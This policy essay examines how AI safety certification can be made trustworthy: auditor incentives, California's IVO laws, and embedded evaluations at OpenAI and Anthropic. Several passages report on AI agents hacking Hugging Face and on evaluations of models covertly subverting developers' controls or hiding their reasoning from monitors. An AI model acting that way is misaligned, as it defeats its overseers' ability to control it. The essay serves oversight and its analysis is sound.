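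His criticism of the sanctions in Fathom's plan is harder to answer. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose real penalties on a developer. Fathom's IVO cannot, and the only way it can punish a developer also cuts off the IVO's own income.

### Making an insurer bear the loss

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative, because an insurer that misjudges a model's risk has to pay the claims with its own capital. An IVO that makes the same mistake may eventually lose a client or its licence.

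Suppose the law requires the developer of the medicines model to carry $500 million of insurance. With good safeguards, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so the insurer pays out $5 million a year on average. With bad safeguards, the chance is 3 per cent and the average payout is $15 million. If the safeguards are bad but the insurer accepts a flattering report and charges $5 million, it loses $10 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has good reason to hire a strict evaluator, and the developer can save $10 million a year in premiums by fixing bad safeguards. If the law also made premiums public, the hospital could use them as a rough grade of the safeguards from a company with money at stake.

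There is a precedent for this. American fire insurers helped to pay for the electrical tests of the 1890s from which Underwriters Laboratories grew.

But the first big claim might not come for decades, even if the chance of one is 3 per cent a year. An underwriter paid by sales could collect many bonuses before then. Insurers that compete for clients may also charge too little, for the same reasons that IVOs may test too little. A regulator would have to ensure that insurers held enough capital to pay claims. Insurance also does nothing about harms for which the developer isn't legally liable.

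The cap on cover is a more basic limit. If a model helped somebody cause $50 billion of damage, the insurer would lose $500 million and other people would bear the remaining 99 per cent, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for a thorough test of that danger. American law deals with a similar problem at nuclear power stations by making operators buy private cover and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident. A pool of AI developers would at least give each of them an interest in the others' safety.

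Insurance is most promising for products like the medicines model, where moderate losses are frequent enough for insurers to learn from them. Insurers have no such record for catastrophes, so they would have to rely on the same evaluators as everyone else.

### An auditor of auditors

After Enron's collapse, Congress let companies keep hiring and paying their own auditors, but in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee those auditors. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects the largest every year and the others at least every three years, and publishes much of what it finds. It can fine a firm or revoke its registration. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees.

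An AI board of this kind could re-run part of the test on the medicines model, read the certifier's notes and ask why the certifier tried only two prompts. With about a dozen certifiers to watch, the board could inspect each one every year.

There is some evidence that inspections improve auditing. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that admitted inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, though the countries weren't a random sample.

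The board's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better, but two decades of inspection haven't made careful work routine. The client still hires the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to please the client, and inspectors have to counter that incentive every year.

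Inspectors can also be compromised. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let KPMG's staff review those files before the inspections. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting case. An AI board would have to recruit from the same few teams that it inspects, so it should wait until the last moment to choose which certificates to re-check, and it should bar its inspectors from joining a certifier soon after they leave.

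### Testing by the government

A government could do the testing itself instead of closely supervising private certifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five leading developers, and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Officials don't depend on developers for business, and a law can give them access that a developer might refuse to a non-profit.

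Staff numbers aren't an obvious obstacle. Suppose the five developers together release forty models a year, and each model needs tests in three fields, such as biology, hacking and autonomy. If each test takes five people 20 working days, the agency needs about 55 full-time testers. It would need more to cope with several launches in the same week, and it would have to compete for testers with companies that pay far better.

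Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a regulator can't enforce much if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the AI companies. It compares AI with medicines, where companies run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration.

Understaffing at an agency does more harm when developers can release a model once the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology examines a proposed framework with this rule. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release, but it couldn't block them. If the center had half the staff it needed, it might let half the models through untested, and a hospital might wrongly assume that the center had examined them all.

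The agency also has to act on what it finds. In Gujarat, doubling government inspections uncovered more violations but didn't significantly reduce pollution. The agency may also face political pressure, since a government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome bad news about them. A mixed system might work best, in which officials test for the dangers where secrecy matters most and private certifiers, subject to inspection, do the rest.

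### California's two laws

California has gone furthest in regulating AI certifiers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, the state's bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs), on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers describes it as having failed. The signed version does not include the proposed protection from lawsuits. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have had the state's attorney general approve the certifiers and would have given a certified developer a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

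The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, provides that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. If the medicines model poisons a patient, the developer can show the court its audit, and the patient's lawyer can show that the audit was poor. The legislature was probably right to weaken the protection, because the more a certificate helps a developer win lawsuits, the more the developer gains from a false one.

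Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency decides which auditors qualify as IVOs. It must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and take into account misrepresentations in audit reports, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses.

But the law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. A developer that wants one chooses it and pays it at market rates. The payment can't depend on the result, so an IVO can't earn a higher fee by reaching a favorable one. Pollrich and Strausz showed that a certifier can respond to such a ban by making its certificates less informative, and SB 813 doesn't prevent this. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods and of relevant changes in its funding, but it has no duty to publish what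 it found about any model.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers all AI auditors, including those that never apply to become IVOs. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client during the previous 12 months. Each report must state its scope, results and limitations, and whether the client followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which is useful because errors in this field take a long time to surface.

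Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses controls "necessary for compliance with state law". This definition fits claims about a company's conduct much better than claims about what a model can do, so a plain count of wrong doses might not qualify.

Given the arithmetic above, the penalties look weak. The agency can investigate alleged violations of AB 1405, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. SB 813 sets no fines. It also doesn't require anyone to repeat an IVO's tests, so detection will depend largely on complaints. IVO status is a tier above registration, so an auditor that lost only that status could apparently keep selling audits.

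On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the main work on the register. So as of December 2026, no developer can hire a designated IVO in California.

### What California's experts want next

The same order asked for advice on stronger rules, and the state released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. Its proposals would require developers of the most advanced models to have them independently tested and IVOs to hold a licence, which the state could revoke for a lack of independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations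 to auditors itself. IVOs would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Evaluators have given the state good reason to take over assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

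Other recommendations would make a false certificate easier to catch, although they aren't about certifiers. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. A former engineer who knows that the company hid 27 wrong doses could then tell the regulator with less fear of a lawsuit.

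Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned on Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Scholl has a similar concern. Bauer-Kahan, however, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. Re-checks would help to determine who is right.

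Hadfield was one of the four outside experts, so the report's support for IVOs isn't an independent judgement of her idea. The panel went further than Fathom's version, which let developers choose whether to opt in. But the panel considered only catastrophic risks, which existing state law limits to events such as one that could kill more than 50 people, so the hospital's wrong doses would not qualify.

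None of this is binding without legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, called the panel's work a starting point and said companies "do not get to grade their own safety". The specific promises CalMatters quotes him making were about incident reporting and the power to shut models down.

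### Rules elsewhere

Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot. AI Frontiers reports that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and that their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Developers would typically choose and pay the IVO. The pilot could produce the first real evidence on whether licensed AI certifiers are strict, if the state counts how many applicants fail and has a second team repeat some of the tests.

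In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill has supporters in both parties, and Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. The bill shares the weakness of the state schemes, because a developer that must hire an IVO can still look for a lenient one. The reports would also be of little use to a hospital unless the overseers published some of what they contain.

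The White House document that six companies signed in September is even weaker. Each company chooses which auditor or evaluator to work with, no law requires anyone to publish the findings, and companies get no special protection in court for taking part.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary 2025 code of practice, which commits them to use qualified outside evaluators. The developer picks the evaluators and reports to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. Following the code makes it easier to satisfy the Commission but gives no immunity from lawsuits.

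The Commission has stronger powers in reserve than any American regulator. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines apply to the developer, not to an evaluator that misreports. The code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it searched early and seriously but found nobody qualified. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it is easy to abuse.

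## Access to the evidence and control over publication

An honest, well-paid and licensed certifier can still issue a misleading certificate, because it can report only what the developer shows it and the contract lets it publish. Suppose the developer of the medicines model promises to investigate every wrong dose that customers report, but ignores one report in twenty. A certifier that picks 60 reports at random from the incident log has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the developer ignored. If the developer picks the 60, the certifier will probably find none and can truthfully write that the developer investigated every report in the sample.

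The table lists the most important contract terms and how a developer could use each one to keep any mention of wrong doses out of a certificate.

| Term | How it could hide wrong doses |
|---|---|
| Scope | The contract covers adults' doses but not children's |
| Model access | The certifier tests a version with extra filters that the hospital won't get |
| Documents | The incident log is not on the list of records |
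| Staff interviews | The engineer who knows about the errors is not on the list of people |
| Approval of assessors | The developer turns down a pharmacologist with a reputation for strictness |
| Advance review | The developer takes three months to read the report, and the hospital signs in the second |
| Redaction | The developer removes the error count as confidential |
| Right to report redactions and refusals | Without it, readers can't tell that the count is missing |
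| Unreleased models | The certifier finds the fault in next month's version and may not mention it |
| Escalation | The manager responsible for the launch settles any dispute |

Most of these terms also have a legitimate purpose. A developer has to check who enters its offices, and it can use advance review to correct mistakes as well as to delay bad news. A reader therefore needs to know the terms, and preferably how often the developer used them.

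### What the certifier takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit depends on the company's good faith. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor trusts much of what the company supplies. The second also covers the organisation around those systems, and the auditor checks more of the company's statements against its records. At the third, the auditor takes little on trust. The fourth is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They consider the first two levels realistic goals and the last two not yet feasible.

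For the medicines model, a first-level auditor might count wrong doses but accept the developer's word that the hospital will get the same model. A second-level auditor would compare the tested version with the one on the developer's servers and interview the staff who deploy it. At the upper levels, the auditor would also have to rule out an undisclosed second incident log, which is far harder because it means showing that no such log exists anywhere in a large company.

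The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its final report will use AEF-1 to document the conditions its staff worked under. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare conditions across reports.

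A shared minimum also gives evaluators more bargaining power. If a developer offers four days of testing and no right to report refusals, an evaluator that declines alone loses the work to a competitor, but if all the qualified evaluators decline, the developer has to improve its offer or release the model without a certificate. However, the standard doesn't bind evaluators that never adopted it, and a developer that wants easy terms can look for one of them.

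### Inside OpenAI in the summer

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested models and saw little of the companies that made them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. In 2026, evaluators began working on developers' premises and in their internal systems, an arrangement the industry calls embedded assessment.

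METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to assess how the company monitors its own AI agents. According to Reuters, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The publication terms were much stricter than the access terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, as they could in some of their earlier evaluations. They expected more transparency in future. OpenAI said it had since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

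Time can limit an investigation as much as a contract can. Three researchers from the same two organisations also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack the software company Hugging Face in July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Three people who each read 200 transcripts a day would get through 3,600 in six days. If one transcript in 10,000 showed a serious problem, they would have about a 30 per cent chance of reading such a transcript.

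### How Anthropic has carried out its pledge

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting evaluators work inside it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

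METR got the first such access in October. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question these as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

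The company negotiated these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared for their trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

METR is the only evaluator with such terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject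 to redactions they may challenge. A favourable review from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because readers don't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic could partly remedy this by publishing the number of reviews it declines to approve.

The most direct objection to METR's arrangement is that it involves too few people. Anthropic compares it with banking supervision, in which inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get teams of rotating examiners with decades of established procedure, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with what they are given. Krell sells security services, so he has some interest in recommending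 more inspection, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests he is right that an evaluator can have more access than it has time to use.

METR's arrangement looks closest to the second level of Brundage and colleagues' scale. It covers the company as well as its models, and METR can check statements against internal records. It still relies on good faith, because Anthropic chose METR, and an embedded team that cannot see the architecture has to accept the company's account of it.

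### The dismissals at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. Around the end of that month, the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed give very different accounts of the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he added that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI was really dismissing him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that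 OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three researchers it fired had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also referred to a breach of trust that the three hadn't mentioned in their statements. He notes that most outside commentators believe the researchers, and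 he thinks the dismissals will damage trust whoever is right.

OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons for the dismissals, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. A company may have to keep such details private, and employees who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral witnesses. METR, which might know more, declined to comment.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a letter in which the researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. In November it signed an agreement with METR, so the first fear proved wrong, but the fear that auditors would get much less access is harder to dismiss.

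Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining staff may now say less to evaluators. Suppose an engineer knows that the medicines model gave 27 wrong doses that the certifier hasn't found. If she thinks speaking up carries a one-in-ten chance of losing a job worth $1 million to her, it costs her $100,000 more on average than staying silent. Private interviews would reduce that risk, as would a written rule on what employees may tell a certifier. The rule would also let the developer dismiss someone who really leaked secrets without seeming to punish cooperation.

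### Four agreements in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes parts of the announcement, which gives each of the four a different job. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

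| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour? | What do models' internal workings show during training? |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Checkpoints from that run | A handful, including at least one internal-only model | Internal models |
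| Records | Training data, test results, records of interventions, flagged behaviour | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety documentation | Internal systems |
| Publication | Two reports, after redaction | Findings, after redaction | One report, after redaction, on released models only | Findings as the work goes on |

METR has the most freedom within its subject because it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but its assessment covers only one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

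Goodfire's work is the least like certification. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. The work may make models safer, but outsiders can rely only on what Goodfire publishes.

The agreements with Apollo and Transluce show how much the detailed terms matter. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, a total of about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their controls, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that no subversion occurred during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

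OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo when sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding looks bad, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

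Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it may suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. The engineer with the 27 wrong doses would therefore have to let her employer know that she wanted to talk, which few people in her position would do after the October dismissals.

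Even when a conversation is authorised, Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Hearsay can be wrong, and an employee's tip often points to a record that the evaluator can then request, so the rule is less restrictive than it sounds.

Transluce's pilot is shorter, running for six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace. It has access to the models' raw chains of thought, which the public doesn't see.

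Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The agreement's best feature is that Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. The committee oversees OpenAI independently of its management, but it is still part of the OpenAI group, and nobody outside the group can overrule a redaction.

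The agreement's main weakness is that it bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters little to the hospital, which buys a released model, but it matters more to everyone else, because an agent can break out of a company's systems before the company releases it. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an internal model, it can tell only the committee.

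### Is this employee-level access?

Critics mainly complain that Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" but gave them much narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that interviews show outsiders what they are overlooking. Korbak called the September promise an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give its subject the final say over much of what it examines. Both may be biased, since Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI and OpenAI had just dismissed Korbak, but Transluce itself supports the central complaint by describing its access as not comparable to an employee's.

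OpenAI replies that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims. It points out that there are no standards for embedded assessment and expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that assessors can ask to talk to more employees and get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Transluce's account supports the expectation of a deeper relationship, since it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't settled.

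A narrow scope can be a sensible way to begin. An evaluator with one well-defined question and the right records may learn more than one with unrestricted access but no plan, and six people at Anthropic can't read everything. But a team with a narrow scope depends on someone else to choose the right question. If the medicines model's worst errors involve children, six weeks of excellent work on adult doses won't find them.

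Mowshowitz's view seems about right. He welcomes the agreements, which no law required, and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he says the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. According to ITPro, OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which are less demanding than Altman's.

### What readers can infer from "withheld"

Readers can treat an omission from a report as bad news only if they know that something was left out. Secret redactions therefore prevent unraveling, the process in which developers disclose results because readers would otherwise assume the worst. Letting certifiers say "the developer withheld this result" partly restores this process.

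Suppose half of all reports never examine a given question. When a report does examine it, the result has a one-in-ten chance of containing a genuine secret, in which case the developer must remove the result, good or bad. The developer can also remove any other result by calling it secret. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If readers can't see that anything is missing, silence has a 55 per cent chance of being innocent. There is a 50 per cent chance that nobody looked and a 5 per cent chance that the developer has a genuine secret. The problem is the same as when developers may have no evidence, and by the same formula, developers will remove every result below 0.43. If the certifier can write that it examined the question and that the developer withheld the result, the chance of an innocent reason falls to 10 per cent, and developers remove only results below 0.24.

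The notice doesn't completely restore the inference, because developers can still hide bad results among the genuine secrets. If half of all results contained genuine secrets, developers would remove everything below 0.41, and the notice would hardly help. If the certifier can also say when a redaction protects no real secret, readers can tell the two groups apart, and a developer gains nothing by hiding a bad result. METR has a similar right at Anthropic. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, it couldn't even say that anything had been redacted.

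Developers can also make the redaction notice uninformative by removing a harmless detail from every report, so that every report carries one. The certifier therefore has to say which conclusion the redaction affects and by how much. Apollo and Transluce can both do this, although neither can show the evidence for its explanation.

A certifier also can't report that evidence was withheld if it never knew the evidence existed. Transluce's right to list refusals covers only what it requests. If a company keeps a second incident log and nobody mentions it, Transluce won't ask for it, and the list of refusals will make its access look more complete than it was. Access to staff and internal messages can reveal such records, so it matters even when a certifier can't quote them.

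Readers can't infer anything from a certifier's silence if a blanket restriction requires it. Transluce, for example, must stay silent about OpenAI's internal-only models whatever it finds. If OpenAI instead decided model by model whether to allow publication, a refusal would at least look suspicious.

Finally, readers have to draw the inference, and Jin and colleagues found that many people don't. A hospital's purchasing department may skip the page that lists the redactions. A certifier can help by stating the effect of the redactions in its conclusion, for example "we can't confirm the error rate for children's doses, because the developer withheld the records".

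### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Outsiders who can reach unreleased models and training code are extra targets for spies and thieves. Reuters reported that the companies also worry about evaluators' staff taking proprietary information to competitors. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a researcher who had read one company's code would still remember it when she started work at the other, even if she behaved well.

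Suppose that a leaked training method would cost a developer $500 million, and that each outsider with access adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak each year. Giving six evaluators access then creates an expected loss of $3 million a year. If keeping devices on the premises, logging access and banning evaluators from moving straight to a competitor's offices prevent nine leaks in ten, the expected loss falls to $300,000 a year. That is small for a company launching a product worth hundreds of millions, and none of these precautions restricts what the certifier may conclude.

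Protecting secrets is a much weaker reason to restrict publication than to restrict access to the evidence. A competitor can't copy a training method from a finding such as "30 wrong doses in 2,000 answers". Most genuine secrets are in the evidence, so a developer can usually protect them and still let the certifier publish its findings.

A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this has led to disputes and redactions. For example, a developer might invent a design that makes its model more capable but its reasoning unreadable. The developer would want to hide the design from competitors, but the public would want to know that monitoring has become less reliable. The certifier could leave out the design and report that the company's monitors caught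 40 of 100 planted violations, compared with 90 for the previous model. Competitors might still infer something about the design from those numbers, but the public's interest in knowing about a safety failure seems to outweigh that loss.

Temporarily delaying publication of results about unreleased models would protect most of what a developer can reasonably want to protect. A company may not want competitors to know about a model before launch, but that secrecy is no longer needed after the launch, and it loses commercial value over time even if the model is never released. An agreement could delay results about an internal model until its release or for six months, whichever is sooner, and let the certifier publish immediately if it finds a danger to people outside the company.

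## How much to believe a given certificate

Suppose the developer gives the hospital a certificate stating that the medicines model cannot help anyone make a poison. How much this should reassure the hospital depends on how likely the danger was beforehand, how often the test detects it, how often the test raises a false alarm, and how often the certifier reports a failure as a pass.

### What a pass is worth

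If 200 of 1,000 models like this one have the dangerous ability, the chance that a given model has it is 20 per cent before testing. The test detects the ability in 70 per cent of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of those that don't.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Pass the test | 60 | 760 | 820 |

If the certifier is honest, 820 of the 1,000 models get a certificate and 60 of those are dangerous. A certified model therefore has about a 7 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 20 per cent for all the models. That chance can't go much lower because the test misses three in ten dangerous models.

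If the certifier reports half of all failures as passes, the certified group gains 70 dangerous models and 20 harmless ones. It then contains 130 dangerous models out of 910, or about 14 per cent. If every model passes, the chance that a certified model is dangerous stays at 20 per cent. A regulator willing to tolerate a 10 per cent chance should accept only the honest certificate, but all three certificates could have the same wording.

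A published failure is stronger evidence than a pass, since 140 of the 180 models that fail are dangerous. But the other 40, more than one in five, are false alarms, so the developer can reasonably ask for a second test.

### Which number matters most

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes | Range | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
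| Chance beforehand | 10% to 40% | 3% to 17% |
| Dangerous models the test detects | 90% to 35% | 3% to 15% |
| False alarms | 1% to 20% | 7% to 9% |
| Failures reported as passes | None to all | 7% to 20% |

How much a pass adds to a reader's confidence that a model is safe depends almost entirely on how likely the certifier was to refuse a dangerous model. That depends on how well the test detects dangerous models and how honestly the certifier reports the results. If a test detects 70 per cent of dangerous models but the certifier hides half of those failures, the certifier stops only 35 per cent of dangerous models. An honest certifier whose hurried test detects only 35 per cent does no better, so knowing that a certifier is honest isn't enough without knowing how good its test is. How much to believe a pass also depends heavily on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test,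 but that isn't a property of the certificate. False alarms, where the certifier refuses a safe model, matter to developers but hardly affect how much to believe a pass.

The best way to estimate detection is a blind trial. Somebody gives the certifier a set of models, some known to have the ability, and counts how many of those it catches. If it catches 14 out of 20 of those, the best estimate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could easily be from 48 to 85 per cent. A pass would then leave a chance of danger between 4 and 12 per cent. Without such a trial, the reader has to judge from the length of the test, the testers' skills and the access they had. A detection rate much lower than 70 per cent is reasonable for a few days' testing of a version that still has its safeguards, or for an audit at the lowest assurance level, which takes much of the developer's material on trust.

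A reader can estimate a certifier's honesty from the share of applicants that fail. In the example, an honest certifier fails 18 per cent of them. One that fails 9 per cent may be hiding half its failures, and an honest certifier would have about a 4 per cent chance of passing all of its first 16 applicants. But a low failure rate may also have an innocent explanation, such as only confident developers applying or the certifier helping them fix faults before the test. The number of applicants who failed at the first attempt would help to distinguish these explanations from dishonesty.

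Before considering the certificate, a reader can estimate the chance that the model has the ability from the share of comparable models in which testers have found it. She can raise that estimate if the developer's previous model came close. If she can't choose between 10 and 40 per cent, she can do the calculation with both, and often the decision will be the same.

How much a second certifier's pass adds depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes. If both tests are honest and their mistakes are unrelated, two passes lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2 per cent. If both teams used the same prompts on the same filtered version, they would probably miss the same dangerous models, and the chance would stay near 7 per cent.

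### What silence is worth

Suppose instead that the hospital is considering a model with no certificate. Half of the 1,000 models have been tested, and developers hide every failure. Of the 500 untested models, 100 are dangerous. Another 90 models failed the test, and 70 of those are dangerous. The group without certificates therefore contains 170 dangerous models out of 590, which raises the chance that the hospital's model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 29.

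The result depends mainly on how common testing is.

| Developers who test | Models with a certificate | Chance that a model without one is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 21% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 74% | 56% |
| All | 82% | 78% |

The hospital can count the certificates in the middle column itself. If four in ten competing products are certified for the same claim, about half of all developers have probably tested. If hardly any are, the lack of a certificate means very little.

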